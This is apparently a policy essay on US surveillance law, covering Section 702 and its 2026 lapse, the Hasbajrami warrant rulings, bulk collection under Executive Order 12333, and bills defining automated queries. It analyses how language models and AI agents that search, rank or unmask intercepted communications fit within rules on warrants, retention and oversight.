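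The court also examined an NSA system that automatically searches Section 702 data for identifiers the agency already uses to collect messages under Executive Order 12333. Nobody confirmed that each search met the Section 702 standard. The government said its policies kept the searches within the rules, and that suspending the searches would seriously weaken the agency's reporting. The court was not fully convinced, and asked whether any of the identifiers could belong to Americans.

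The court has taken one precaution about automation in how the NSA shares Section 702 information. An NSA analyst must review the information before the agency passes it on, and the government must promptly tell the court if it changes that requirement or finds that information went out without a review. This would prevent a model from sending its own reports about Americans to other agencies unnoticed, but it would not affect how the model chose the messages that the analyst reviewed.

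### The ruling of March 17, 2026

When the court renewed the Section 702 programme in March 2026, it was concerned about filtering tools that resembled the FBI's. WIRED reported that these tools let analysts pull Americans' messages out of intercepted data without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires. The New York Times had reported in April, citing the administration's talking points, that the court counted use of the tools as searches for Americans and ordered the agencies to rebuild them. Senator Alex Padilla said the Justice Department's appeal concerns limits on its filtering tools.

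If these accounts are right, several agencies had built tools that narrowed a collection to one American's messages and had not treated this as a search, so the FBI's filter was not an isolated design mistake.

The consequences for language models depend on the court's reasons. The court may have reasoned, as the Justice Department did in 2025, that the software used an American's account as a search term. In that case, a model that ranks messages by meaning would be largely unaffected. But the court may have been more concerned that an analyst ended up reading the messages of a particular American whom nobody had justified searching for. On that reasoning, the ruling could apply to almost any software that picks out Americans for an analyst's attention, including some of what the NSA now treats as processing.

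The government has kept the opinion secret despite repeated requests from senators. On April 30 the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Tom Cotton, and its senior Democrat, Mark Warner, agreed to ask for its release within 15 days. The Intercept (2026) described this as a concession to Senator Ron Wyden, who had wanted a shorter extension of Section 702 than the 45 days Congress approved. According to the letter, which appears in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* from Wyden's office, senators needed the ruling to inform their debate on renewing the law.

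The administration missed that date. On June 3 Wyden (2026) told colleagues that the ruling described "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights, and urged them to read his classified summary. In July Todd Blanche, now the attorney general, answered "Yes" when a senator asked in writing whether he would declassify the opinion by the 180-day deadline. After the deadline passed, Wyden and another Democratic senator, Adam Schiff, wrote to Blanche and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, accusing the administration of breaking the law. Their letter, which became public on October 26, demanded an explanation and the names of the officials responsible by November 6. The opinion was still secret when EPIC sued for it later that month.

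Clayton had said before his confirmation that the government was "working arduously" to release the opinion, and redacting a ruling about several agencies' tools probably does take time. But the government could publish a summary of the court's legal reasoning without revealing how each tool works. It released a fairly detailed description of the FBI's filter in 2025, six months after the court's opinion.

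Wyden's account of serious abuses is compatible with the court's decision to approve the programme for another year. In 2022 the court called the FBI's violations "persistent and widespread" but still approved its rules, because it expected the latest reforms to work. The 2026 opinion might describe a comparable failure, or mainly a technical dispute about when filtering becomes searching. Senator Dick Durbin, who has read it, told colleagues in June that it would change how they saw FISA and the rights of Americans.

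### An oversight board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has access to classified information and is independent of the FBI and the Justice Department, so it could examine the filters without reviewing its own work. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members. Its April 2026 report on Section 702 lists one member, Beth Williams. The board no longer had a quorum to vote, so the report presents only the staff's analysis.

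The staff broadly support Section 702. They say that searches for Americans have helped prevent threats to lives and infrastructure, and that the 2024 reforms have improved privacy. But they caution that there is too little data to judge the reforms fully. They also call the FBI's earlier use of the filter a privacy risk and say the bureau's systems still need work.

The report repeats the board's unanimous 2014 conclusion that Section 702 would be a "relatively poor vehicle" for repressing dissent, because it does not allow comprehensive monitoring of any American. That is a fair point about collection, but the board made it before the FBI searched for the 133 people arrested in 2020. An official who wants to discredit a movement may need only one member's embarrassing foreign contact, and a batch job can check thousands of members for such a contact.

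A board with members from both parties could have said whether it was convinced by the staff's reassurance. The absence of such a board matters more because the Justice Department produced the audits and the compliance figures and also appealed the March ruling. But the department's lawyers have often been tough on the FBI, and they themselves concluded that the filter ran searches.

### The FBI and the three tests

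The rules on searches protected the woman in Chicago whether an agent typed her address or clicked on it in a list, but only the agent who typed it was likely to know the rules applied. The filter's designers had not built the legal requirements into it, so in practice her protection depended on which method the agent used.

No law limits how many Americans the FBI may search for. The number has fallen by more than 99% since 2021 because searching now requires a deliberate choice, a written reason and someone else's approval. This drop is the best evidence that a practical limit can work without a legal maximum. But the limit depends largely on the effort searching takes, and software that writes the reasons or suggests the names would reduce that effort again.

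Justice Department lawyers check every recorded FBI search for an American and report violations to the court, which makes outside review of these searches stronger than anywhere else in the Section 702 programme. But the lawyers could not say how many searches had been run with the filter tool. An auditor could find such uncounted searches by comparing the query log with a separate record of all Americans' messages that agents opened. Any message without a matching query would have been found with some other tool.

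## A court requires a warrant to search for an American, and Congress lets the law lapse

The FBI's supervisors and the Justice Department's auditors work for the executive branch. If a warrant were required, an agent would need a judge's approval before reading an American's messages. One federal court has held that the Constitution requires a warrant for such searches, although the defendant still lost.

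### The case of Agron Hasbajrami

Agron Hasbajrami was a lawful permanent resident, which made him a U.S. person. On September 6, 2011, officers arrested him at Kennedy Airport in New York as he tried to board a flight to Turkey. Prosecutors alleged he was going to Pakistan to join a terrorist organisation and fight American forces. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists, and the court sentenced him to 15 years.

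After he had begun his sentence, the government disclosed that some of its evidence derived from messages it had collected under Section 702. A judge let him withdraw his plea but refused to exclude the evidence. He pleaded guilty again, on condition that he could appeal that refusal.

In 2019 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, upheld most of the collection. The court held that when the government lawfully intercepts a foreigner's email, it does not need a warrant to continue after learning that one of the correspondents is American. The same reasoning would cover the wedding email from Chicago.

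The court took a different view of searching the stored messages. At the hearing, the government would neither confirm nor deny that anyone had searched for Hasbajrami. The judges wrote that there were good reasons to treat a query as "a separate Fourth Amendment event" that must itself be reasonable, even if the collection was lawful. According to the Congressional Research Service, they were concerned that Section 702 gathers so much that searching it for an American begins to resemble a general warrant, which allows a search without naming a suspect or a crime. They also thought that a query makes it easy to collect wide-ranging information about someone agents are already investigating. They added that much may depend on who searches which database, since an FBI agent who checks the bureau's own files is doing ordinary police work. The record didn't contain enough information to decide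 the matter, so they sent it back to the district court.

There, Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall ruled in *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2025) that the searches had presumptively required a warrant. She relied on *Riley v. California*, a 2014 Supreme Court decision that police who lawfully seize a phone during an arrest still need a warrant to search it. By the same logic, the government could lawfully hold Hasbajrami's emails but still needed a warrant to search them. Otherwise, she wrote, law enforcement could collect a store of Americans' messages and search it on demand.

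The government objected that requiring a warrant would be "anomalous" for messages that staff had already reviewed under the minimization rules. DeArcy Hall answered that those rules exist to protect Americans, so the government could not use them to justify opening Americans' messages. An agency might one day raise the same objection about messages that a language model has already labelled, and the same answer would apply.

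Courts have long allowed some foreign intelligence surveillance without a warrant. The exception applies if the purpose goes beyond ordinary law enforcement and a warrant would hinder the collection of time-sensitive information. DeArcy Hall accepted that the searches met the first condition but found that they did not meet the second. They took place over many months, and investigators had interviewed Hasbajrami in May 2011, four months before his arrest. She found it "simply inconceivable" that getting a warrant would have frustrated the government's aims. Even if the exception had applied, she would have found the searches unreasonable.

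Hasbajrami still lost, because evidence from an unlawful search is admissible if the agents reasonably believed they were acting lawfully. In 2011, the agents in his case had followed rules that the FISA Court had approved.

This makes the ruling weaker in practice than it looks. An agent who follows the FISA Court's rules today could probably also claim good faith. Excluding evidence helps only criminal defendants, and only if prosecutors disclose where the evidence came from. Someone who ends up on a watchlist after a search may never learn of the search. The Congressional Research Service reports that some commentators also fear that agencies will avoid the warrant requirement by claiming that every search is urgent.

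The Second Circuit heard a second appeal on April 28, 2026, according to the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group that filed a brief supporting the warrant requirement. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. It could uphold the result on good faith alone, without deciding whether a warrant was required.

### Why the FISA Court disagrees

The FISA Court ruled in 2024 that a search for an American in Section 702 data does not need a warrant. It judged the programme's rules on targeting, minimization and queries together and found them consistent with the Fourth Amendment. On this view, a search that follows reasonable rules needs no separate approval. Lawfare observed in 2025 that DeArcy Hall's opinion "stands alone" in requiring a warrant.

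The FISA Court's position resembles the usual treatment of wiretaps. Detectives who record a suspect's calls under a warrant do not ordinarily need a second warrant to replay the recordings and listen for someone else. But a judge examined the evidence against the suspect before the recording began. Under Section 702, no judge has considered the facts about either the foreign target or the American.

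If the Second Circuit sides with DeArcy Hall, the FISA Court could continue to approve warrantless searches while trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont exclude what those searches found.

Neither approach fully deals with a language model. DeArcy Hall's ruling concerns searches that use a term associated with an American. The Second Circuit's comparison with a general warrant seems to fit a model that scores all 10 million messages in a database even better than it fits a search for one man's email address. But the court's concern about gathering information on a person already under investigation does not apply when the software is not looking for a particular person. The Second Circuit also wrote that "storage has little significance in its own right". Labelling and ranking fall somewhere between storage and a query, and the *Hasbajrami* rulings do not decide which they resemble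 more.

A warrant requirement is also hard to apply in practice, because a judge can decide whether there is probable cause to search for the woman in Chicago, but not for an American whom a model has not yet found. The FISA Court's approach may be better suited to this, although it gives less protection against searches by name. A court that reviews the whole programme each year can set conditions for a ranking tool, as it apparently did for filters in March 2026, whereas a judge who hears applications about one suspect at a time would never see the tool.

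### The government's case against a warrant

Intelligence officials say that searches for Americans are urgent and often protect the person being searched for. ODNI's *The Value of U.S. Person Queries of FISA Section 702* (2026) cites searches used to warn companies under attack by foreign hackers and to identify Americans targeted by a foreign power.

A warrant requirement would prevent some searches altogether, which is a bigger problem than delay. The agencies say that they often search for an American as the first step in assessing a threat, when they "may not have probable cause". A hospital whose network is under attack, for example, has committed no crime, and nobody could show probable cause to believe that it is an agent of a foreign power.

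*Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), an essay by the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replies that the government could likely show probable cause when it has adequate reason to think an American is involved in a threat. Bills in Congress also make exceptions for emergencies. The essay cites the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's 2023 finding that the agencies had not shown these searches to have "nearly as significant value" as the programme overall.

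According to a widely used government statistic, more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 information. That figure strongly supports continuing to collect foreigners' messages, but it does not measure how much of the briefing depends on searches for Americans.

A warrant requirement is hardest to defend when a foreign intelligence service is cultivating an American who does not know it. The FBI might have too little evidence for a warrant and no immediate danger to justify searching without one. It could ask the American for permission to search, but that might alert the service or reveal how the FBI learned of the service's interest.

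### From a tied vote to the lapse

In April 2024 the House of Representatives split 212–212 on an amendment requiring a warrant, as Del Valle reported in *House votes to reauthorize FISA, without the warrant requirement amendment* (2024). The tie defeated the amendment, and Congress renewed Section 702 for two years without a warrant requirement.

The Trump administration wanted the law renewed without changes, according to a speech by Senator Dick Durbin in the Congressional Record. In April 2026, Republican defections in the House defeated a five-year extension and then an 18-month one. Congress extended the April 20 deadline by ten days. On April 29, the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, with 42 Democrats in favour and 22 Republicans against, New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported.

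That bill added oversight provisions and criminal penalties for abuse, but no warrant requirement, according to The Washington Times (2026). The House record for that day, on congress.wiki (2026), includes bill text under which the government "may seek" a court order or a warrant when targeting a U.S. person. Since the government could already do so, the wording would have changed little. The Senate declined to take up the three-year bill and instead passed a 45-day extension, which the House approved 261 to 111.

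Support fell further when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead ODNI for a short period. Democrats who had backed the programme turned against renewal, as Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. In June the House considered a bill to move the expiry date to July 2, according to the Congressional Record. Renewal failed that month when 19 Republicans and most Democrats voted against it, as Dragu (2026) reports in *FISA 702 Defeated*.

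Congress let Section 702, under which the government could collect Americans' messages, lapse on June 12, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the repeal was automatic and covered all of Title VII of FISA. It therefore also ended a protection for Americans, the requirement in Sections 703 and 704 that the government get a court order to target them abroad.

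### Surveillance under a repealed law

Little changed immediately. Under the transition rules, existing orders remain in force until they expire, and the FISA Court approved the programme for a year on March 17, 2026, so it can continue until March 17, 2027. Companies must still hand over messages and have legal protection when they do. The court still supervises the programme and can hold a company in contempt for refusing to comply with an order.

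After that, the government would generally need a traditional FISA order, based on probable cause, for each target whose messages it wanted to collect inside the United States. For the 349,823 targets of 2025, that would mean about 1,400 applications every working day. Many would fail even if the court could keep up. The port clerk in the earlier example has no tie to any foreign power, so no judge could find that the clerk was an agent of one.

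It is less clear what would happen to the messages already stored. If the NSA's five-year limit continues to apply, the last ones could remain in its databases until March 2032. The Congressional Research Service thinks that without Section 702 the government would probably need individual court orders to search the data for Americans. If so, letting the law lapse would achieve much of what supporters of a warrant wanted, but it would also end a programme that most of them want to keep and reform. It would do less to restrict searches that don't name an American.

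The administration might also try to collect the same information another way. A few days before the lapse, the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. They urged the government to find other ways to monitor the affected targets and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap.

### The lame-duck session

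Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms but do not take control until January. Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, want to renew the law before then. Himes argued for acting early because "it's going to be a very different 702" if the next Congress writes it (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to achieving them.

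Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. More than 25 civil society groups objected on November 12, writing that this would avoid a proper debate and vote. Later that month, it was also publicly known that the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director had warned Congress in a joint letter that delay would endanger Americans at home and troops abroad.

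As of November 18, negotiators from the two chambers had not settled whether the defence bill would include Section 702. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an account the privacy site anoni.net published on December 4, reports no later decision. A renewal in December would probably leave out a warrant requirement, which the next Congress looks more likely to adopt.

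### How one bill defines a search

Wyden introduced *S. 4738* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on June 10, two days before Section 702 lapsed. The bill would have extended the section until March 12, 2027. Because the section has lapsed, Congress would now have to restore it and change the dates. The bill's definitions still matter because they directly address automated searches.

Under current rules, a query requires a search term. The bill would define a query as using "any technique, whether manual or automated," to detect or retrieve Section 702 information. A person who reads results a search has already retrieved would not be making another query. The definition would also cover searching a subset of a database, so using a filter like the FBI's would clearly count as a query.

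The definition would also greatly narrow the NSA's exemption for processing. Turning messages into vectors might remain exempt, since this detects nothing by itself. But a model that labels messages as threatening or ranks new messages overnight is detecting information, so its use would require a significant foreign-intelligence purpose, a reasonable likelihood of retrieving foreign intelligence, and a written record.

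The bill's warrant requirement is narrower and applies to a "covered query", which either uses a term associated with a protected person or has a significant purpose of finding information about one. Protected persons are U.S. persons and anyone reasonably believed to be in the United States. Officials could run a covered query without a warrant, but they would need a warrant, a suitable court order, or an applicable exception to read the content it returned.

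Suppose an analyst asks who is organising a protest outside a U.S. embassy. That would be a query, and the analyst would have to record a reason for it. It would be a covered query only if finding Americans, or people in the United States, was a significant part of its purpose. Otherwise, the analyst would not need a warrant to read the Americans' messages that the search returned. The same question about a protest in Chicago would almost certainly be covered.

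Using a model to rank every message by urgency would also be a query, and whether it required a warrant would again depend on the query's purpose. Purpose is harder to establish for a system that runs continuously than for a single search. If officials instruct the model to look for threats inside the United States, a court could reasonably find that detecting people there is a significant purpose. If the instructions mention only foreign governments, Americans' messages may still rank near the top, and officials could read them.

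The bill deals best with an agent that finds an American's phone number and searches for it. The number is a term associated with a protected person, and the bill makes no exception for an agent that had not set out to find such a number. Agencies would have to attribute an automated search to the employee who was its "proximate cause", meaning the one whose action led directly to it. They would therefore attribute an agent's 500 follow-up searches to the analyst who set it to work.

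The bill leaves two gaps. Its ban on access applies to any "officer or employee", so an agency might argue that an AI agent may read the results even if the analyst may not. The rule about attribution suggests otherwise, because it also covers automated access, but Congress could settle this by adding a few words. The bill also requires agencies to record the search terms, the date, the employee and the justification, but a ranking model may have no search terms, and agencies would not have to save its instructions, its scores or the version they used.

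### Choosing what triggers the warrant

Two other Senate bills, S. 3893 and S. 4082, would require a warrant to access Americans' information collected under Section 702, according to the Congressional Research Service. Americans for Responsible Innovation supports S. 4082, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, partly because it expects the bill to prevent warrantless AI analysis of Americans' messages.

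How a rule about access would affect the protest question, the ranking model and the follow-up search depends on what counts as access. If access means an official reading a message, an agency could let a model search and rank everything but would need a warrant before anyone opened an American's message, whatever the question had been. If software can also "access" a message, the agency would need the warrant before running the model. If the rule applies only to the results of searches for Americans, it would cover the follow-up search but not the other two. A good definition would state which of these Congress intends.

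In April 2026, Himes offered an amendment that would have required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of queries involving Americans, political organisations or non-profits, with limited exceptions (Office of Rep. Jim Himes, 2026). Because the rule was for the FBI, it would not have stopped an NSA analyst from reading the results of the protest search.

*Why Bother “Querying” FISA Databases When You Can “Prompt” Instead?* (2026), an essay by the privacy group Restore the Fourth, proposes the strictest trigger for a warrant. Whenever a language model ingests an American's messages, the proposal would treat that as a query that needs a warrant. The essay warns that agents could otherwise prompt a model without logging or justifying the prompt. This overstates the gap, because the NSA's current rules already treat such a prompt as a query, though a prompt that doesn't name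 an American does avoid the extra rules that apply when one is named.

The table compares the possible triggers.

| Warrant trigger | Protest question without a name | Ranking of all messages | Agent's search for an American's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American's identifier in the search | No | No | Yes |
| Identifier or purpose, as in the U.S. Senate bill S. 4738 | Only if finding protected people is a significant purpose | Only if finding protected people is a significant purpose | Yes |
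| An American's message in the results | Yes, before an official reads it | Yes, before an official reads it | Yes, before an official reads it |
| A model's access to an American's message | Yes, before the search | Yes, before the ranking | Yes, before the agent reads anything |

A trigger based on identifiers would create the least work. The FBI used 7,413 U.S.-person search terms in 2025. If each needed a warrant application that took ten hours, the work would fill about 37 working years. If the FBI needed a warrant only to read results, and one search in ten returned anything, the work would fill less than four. A bigger drawback than the work would be losing the searches for which the FBI could not show probable cause.

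S. 4738 would lessen that problem with exceptions for consent, defensive cybersecurity and imminent threats of death or serious injury. The hospital could agree to a search, or the FBI could search to protect the hospital's network. After an emergency search, the government would have seven days to explain the search to the FISA Court, which would then have seven days to decide whether there had been an emergency. If the court found no emergency, prosecutors could not use the results in court. But the bill would also require agencies to keep records of much automated work that is now exempt, and they might have to redesign their systems to do so.

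A trigger based on results would need software that can recognise Americans' messages and hold them back. The technology for holding messages back is familiar. DeArcy Hall describes an FBI system that told agents without the right training that a search had found something, but did not let them read it. Recognising Americans' messages is harder. The protest search in the earlier example flagged about 10,000 messages, 200 of which involved Americans. A model that recognised 90% of those 200, and mistook 5% of the foreign messages for American ones, would let 20 Americans' messages through and hold back about 500 foreign ones.

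The analyst would then have to justify opening an American's message without having read it, perhaps with only the software's score as evidence. Fewer than one in a hundred of the messages the first model flagged were relevant, so a flag could hardly amount to probable cause. With the second, more capable model, the share rose to about 45%. A score that reliable might help to support a warrant if the subject were a bomb plot, but organising a protest is not a crime. More accurate software would make a warrant requirement with this trigger less burdensome, because it would flag fewer irrelevant Americans' messages and give a judge better evidence about the rest.

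A warrant requirement triggered by a model's access to messages would protect Americans most, but it would also burden the agency most. The agency would need warrants covering all 200,000 of the Americans' messages in the database before a model could answer one question about the protest. It would also have to identify those messages, and the easiest way to do that is to have a model read them. Taken literally, the rule would forbid software that reads messages in order to delete Americans' irrelevant ones. An exception for deletion would solve that problem, but agencies still could not use language models on most mixed collections.

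The results trigger seems the best of these for searches without a name, because it applies when an official is about to learn something about a particular American. Congress could combine it with S. 4738's broad definition of a query, so that agencies also had to record the automated work done before that point. Congress would still need a separate rule for software that acts on a message without showing it to anyone, such as the algorithm that adds a name to a no-fly list.

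### A warrant rule under the three tests

The *Hasbajrami* ruling protects an American when someone searches for that person, and its logic should also apply when an AI agent runs the search. The ruling does not clearly protect an American whose message a model finds while looking for something else. S. 4738 would apply some rules to that kind of search but often would not require a warrant.

None of the proposals caps the number of Americans whose messages the government may search. A warrant requirement would limit the number in practice, because each application takes time and needs evidence. Language models could draft applications quickly, as they could draft the FBI's written reasons, but a judge would still have to find probable cause in each case. The judge's review would be harder to automate than a supervisor's approval, though a warrant requirement triggered only by identifiers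 would not affect searches without names.

A warrant would also require approval from a judge, outside the executive branch, before an official read the messages, whereas the Justice Department's audits come afterwards. So far, neither the lapse nor *Hasbajrami* has changed who approves a search.

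## Bulk collection abroad under Executive Order 12333

The definition of a query in S. 4738 covers only Section 702 information. The NSA also intercepts messages under Executive Order 12333, where no court approves the targets or the rules. An agency working under the order doesn't always need a selector, so it can copy everything on a foreign cable and decide later what to look for.

Just Security calls it almost certain that agencies collect far more under Executive Order 12333 than under Section 702. That seems likely, since tapping a whole cable captures more than targeting a list of accounts, but the government publishes no totals.

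### Every mobile call in the Bahamas

In May 2014 The Intercept (2014) revealed that the NSA was recording every mobile phone call on the Bahamian network and keeping the audio for up to 30 days. According to ABC News' *Ah, Bahamas* (2014), the agency gained access through the U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration's relationship with the Bahamian government, which did not know about the recording. The recording system, codenamed SOMALGET, was part of a larger programme, MYSTIC, which gathered metadata (the time, source and destination of each call) in several countries, including Mexico, Kenya and the Philippines. The countries had a combined population of more than 250 million, according to the original report, quoted by Statewatch.

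Recording everything let an analyst who first heard of a suspect on Friday listen to that person's calls from three weeks earlier, a capability the NSA called "retrospective retrieval", according to Privacy SOS.

Millions of Americans visit the Bahamas each year. If the woman from Chicago had phoned a restaurant in Nassau while on holiday there, the NSA would have recorded the call and had little reason to treat her as an American. Under the Department of Defense's *Procedures Governing the Conduct of DoD Intelligence Activities* (2021), an annex that sets the NSA's current rules for interception under the order, the agency presumes that anyone outside the United States is a foreigner unless it has specific information to the contrary.

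No one has published the number of calls, so the following figures are invented. If people on the network made 1.5 million calls a day, averaging two minutes each, the 30-day store would hold 45 million calls, or 1.5 million hours of audio. One analyst would need 750 working years to listen to it all. If one call in 50 included an American, 900,000 of the stored calls would involve Americans, and analysts would have listened to hardly any of them.

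Software can now transcribe calls and search the transcripts by meaning. At 150 words a minute, the whole month of calls would come to 13.5 billion words, or about 80 gigabytes of plain text, which would fit on a laptop. The 30-day window was probably a limit on storage. An agency that kept transcripts instead of audio could keep them until it reached a legal time limit.

### The CIA's bulk records

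The CIA runs bulk programmes of its own under the order. In April 2021 two members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Wyden and Heinrich (2021), wrote to the heads of ODNI and the CIA that the agency had operated one of these programmes "entirely outside the statutory framework" that Congress and the public believed to govern such collection. The committee had not known the programme's full extent until the previous month, when the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) delivered a review. The letter became public in February 2022, with the kind of records still redacted.

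The CIA released material on a second programme at the same time. PCLOB's *Oversight Reports* describes the programme as financial data activities supporting counterterrorism work against the Islamic State group. The data included Americans' financial records, according to Just Security.

The board's staff looked at how CIA analysts searched for information about Americans in the data from the programme that worried the senators. A pop-up reminded analysts that they needed a foreign-intelligence purpose, but they did not have to record it. An auditor could therefore see that a search had taken place, but not whether the analyst had a good reason for it. The pop-up would restrain an AI agent even less, since the agent could dismiss it 500 times a day.

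The CIA replied that much of its core work falls outside FISA but is still subject to the executive order, other U.S. law, and procedures that its director and the attorney general approve. That is correct, but the senators objected that the programme had none of the outside oversight that comes with FISA, not that it had no rules. They also objected that Congress had spent years limiting bulk collection of Americans' records without knowing that the CIA had its own programme.

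### What the XKEYSCORE report discloses

Savage (2024), in *PCLOB Releases Its (Very Redacted) XKEYSCORE Study*, describes XKEYSCORE as the software that NSA analysts use to search the agency's vast store of intercepts. The store includes messages collected in bulk abroad and messages between foreigners that merely cross American networks, so Executive Order 12333 can cover some interception on U.S. soil.

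The oversight board announced its study of such programmes in 2014 and finished the XKEYSCORE report in December 2020. In 2021 the government declassified a statement by Travis LeBlanc, a Democratic member of the board, who thought the report read like a "book report summary" of the programme. The board released a declassified version of the report more than three years after finishing it, so heavily redacted that Savage found nothing newsworthy in it beyond what had come out in 2021.

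LeBlanc's complaints are more informative than the report. According to FedScoop, he said the board had not worked out how many people XKEYSCORE affected, how much data it analysed, or how many attacks it had helped to stop. He said the board had also not followed up on compliance incidents, some of which the NSA had classed as "questionable intelligence activities". He also faulted the NSA for failing to show that it had analysed the programme's legality before using it. The agency did accept a recommendation on training analysts.

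emptywheel's *The Republican PCLOB Cover-Up of NSA's XKEYSCORE Use Is More Troubling* quotes a passage of the statement about a rejected proposal to tag Americans' data. A tag on each message would have given an inspector something to count. It would also have made it easier to keep a language model away from those messages, or to check afterwards how many it had read.

### Six purposes for bulk collection

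Executive Order 14086 limits what agencies may do with signals intelligence they collect in bulk. They may use it only to protect against:

- terrorism and hostage-taking
- espionage, sabotage and assassination
- weapons of mass destruction
- cyberattacks
- threats to American or allied personnel
- international crime connected with one of the other five

Before collecting in bulk, an agency must also determine that it cannot reasonably get the information by targeted collection. The NSA's own procedures give the same priority to targeted collection.

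On this point the rules for bulk data are stricter than those for Section 702. The Chicago woman's remark about a trade delegation might count as foreign intelligence if it turned up in the journalist's account, but an analyst could not search a bulk store for it, because trade diplomacy is not on the list.

But the list does not limit how many calls software may examine. To find the few calls in Nassau that concern terrorism, a model has to score all 45 million. The president can also add purposes to the list, and can keep an addition secret if publishing it would endanger national security.

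### When a message counts as collected

Many of the Defense Department's privacy rules apply only to information that it has "collected". For decades, under rules from 1982, information counted as collected only when an employee had received it for official use and had taken some affirmative step towards using or keeping it. A training handbook that The Intercept (2014) published warned intelligence staff not to be misled by the word's ordinary meaning.

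Suppose the NSA had recorded the call to the restaurant, transcribed it and had a model score the full transcript for signs of drug trafficking. Under the old definition, the agency could have argued that it had not collected the call, because a program is not an employee. On that reading, the retention limits would not have started to run.

In 2016, six years before ChatGPT came out, the department changed its definition of collection and called this one of the key changes in its new manual (Department of Defense, 2016). Information now counts as collected when an intelligence component receives it. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command explains that collection triggers the protections, including time limits and mandatory deletion. This is an improvement because the call is protected from the moment it arrives, even if only a machine ever reads it.

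The manual does not count information as collected if it only passes momentarily through a component's computers. That exception makes more sense for a router than for a model that could analyze a stream of traffic, keep the 1% it flagged and discard the rest. The agency would have a good argument that it had never collected the other 99%, even though the model had used those messages to decide what to keep.

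### Searching the NSA's bulk data

The NSA's 2021 annex lets software prepare data for analysis, for example by labelling it or combining intercepts with other information, possibly including records bought from data brokers. If this work retrieves the contents of messages "for human inspection", the rules on queries apply.

Those words resemble the interpretation that the FISA Court found unpersuasive in 2023. The NSA's Section 702 rules also do not extend the processing exemption to software that acts on information without showing it to anyone, as in the court's example of the no-fly list. The annex's provision on processing mentions only the human reader. The rules on sharing might still stop an algorithm from putting the woman on such a list, since that would mean sending her name to another agency. But they would not cover an algorithm that used her call only to decide whose calls to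 analyse next, because it would send nothing to anyone.

The annex also suits semantic search better than the Section 702 rules do because one of its duties depends on a query's likely results. When a search term is reasonably likely to return Americans' messages, or has done so before, analysts must design the query to exclude the irrelevant ones as far as practicable. The annex recognises terms that describe a subject as well as those that identify a person, so this duty should cover a question about who is organising a protest, even though it names nobody. Language models could make the duty stricter, because software that can identify what a call is about makes it more practicable to screen out irrelevant calls, such as a restaurant booking.

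The annex also restricts searches for particular Americans. The permitted grounds include the person's consent, an existing FISA order, and approval by the NSA's director or the attorney general. Metadata analysis has a separate exception.

According to Just Security, the protections under Executive Order 12333 are generally weaker than those under Section 702. This is clearly true of the FBI, which has no specific rules for searching data collected under the order for information about Americans and needs only a "valid purpose" that complies with the law. It is less clearly true of the NSA's written rules, whose main weakness is that the executive branch alone writes, interprets and enforces them. The annex expressly creates no rights enforceable in court.

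### Keeping messages past five years

Agencies generally have to delete unreviewed information about Americans after five years. They can keep it longer if a senior official determines in writing that it serves an authorised foreign-intelligence requirement, which is a standing question the government wants its agencies to answer. Just Security predicts that language models will undermine this limit by writing the justifications. There is no public evidence that any agency has used a model this way.

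The prediction is plausible because a message has to match only one requirement. If a message has a chance p of plausibly matching any given requirement, and the matches are independent, its chance of matching at least one of n requirements is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 2%. An analyst who knows five requirements well would find a match for about 10% of messages, while a model that checked each message against 100 requirements would find a match for about 87%. Of the 200,000 messages involving Americans in the earlier example, the analyst would keep about 19,000 and the model about 173,000. Real requirements overlap, so the true gap would be smaller, but it would still grow with the number of requirements the model checked.

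An official would still have to sign the justifications. Reading 173,000 of them at one minute each would take nearly a year and a half of working time, so officials would be tempted to approve them in batches. A conscientious official could read a random sample of 200 and reject the whole batch if more than a few were weak. This would work well against careless justifications but less well against individually reasonable ones, because the problem is the number of messages that have some conceivable use.

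Just Security also expects analysts to mark more messages as potentially valuable, because a model may later find connections a person would miss. This is the harder problem, and it could happen even if people wrote every justification themselves. In 2015, an analyst could admit that a message would never be read again, but an analyst can't say that about any message if a model can reread the entire store every night.

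Access controls could reduce the harm. An agency might move messages older than five years into a separate store and require new approval before a model could read them. The agency would keep the information, but routine searches would not return it.

### Putting a name to "USP1"

A reader who wants to know the name behind a masking label such as "USP1" must ask the agency that wrote the intelligence report. The agency decides whether the reader has a legitimate need for the name and records its decision.

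A language model might work out the name without anyone requesting it. One report might describe USP1 as an employee of a Chicago manufacturer that is joining a trade delegation, and a second might mention USP1's relative, a journalist in London. If the manufacturer has 4,000 employees and one in 200 has a close relative in London, 20 people fit. Adding the relative's profession would probably leave one. An analyst could do this in an afternoon with a search engine, but a model could do it for every masked name in a thousand reports, and the experiments on forum users suggest that it would often succeed.

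This too is a prediction, since nobody has published a test on masked intelligence reports, which may contain fewer clues than years of forum posts. The model might also pick the wrong employee. A formal request produces the right name because the agency that wrote the report knows who USP1 is, but a model's guess isn't checked against what the agency knows. Just Security warns that the guess could still influence which databases an analyst searches next, or end up in an FBI investigation or an immigration case.

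Existing intelligence directives offer some protection. They require analysts to cite their sources in finished reports and to distinguish what they know from what they infer, so an analyst could not properly present a model's guess as fact. But these standards apply only to finished reports, and a lead that never appears in a report may still cause harm.

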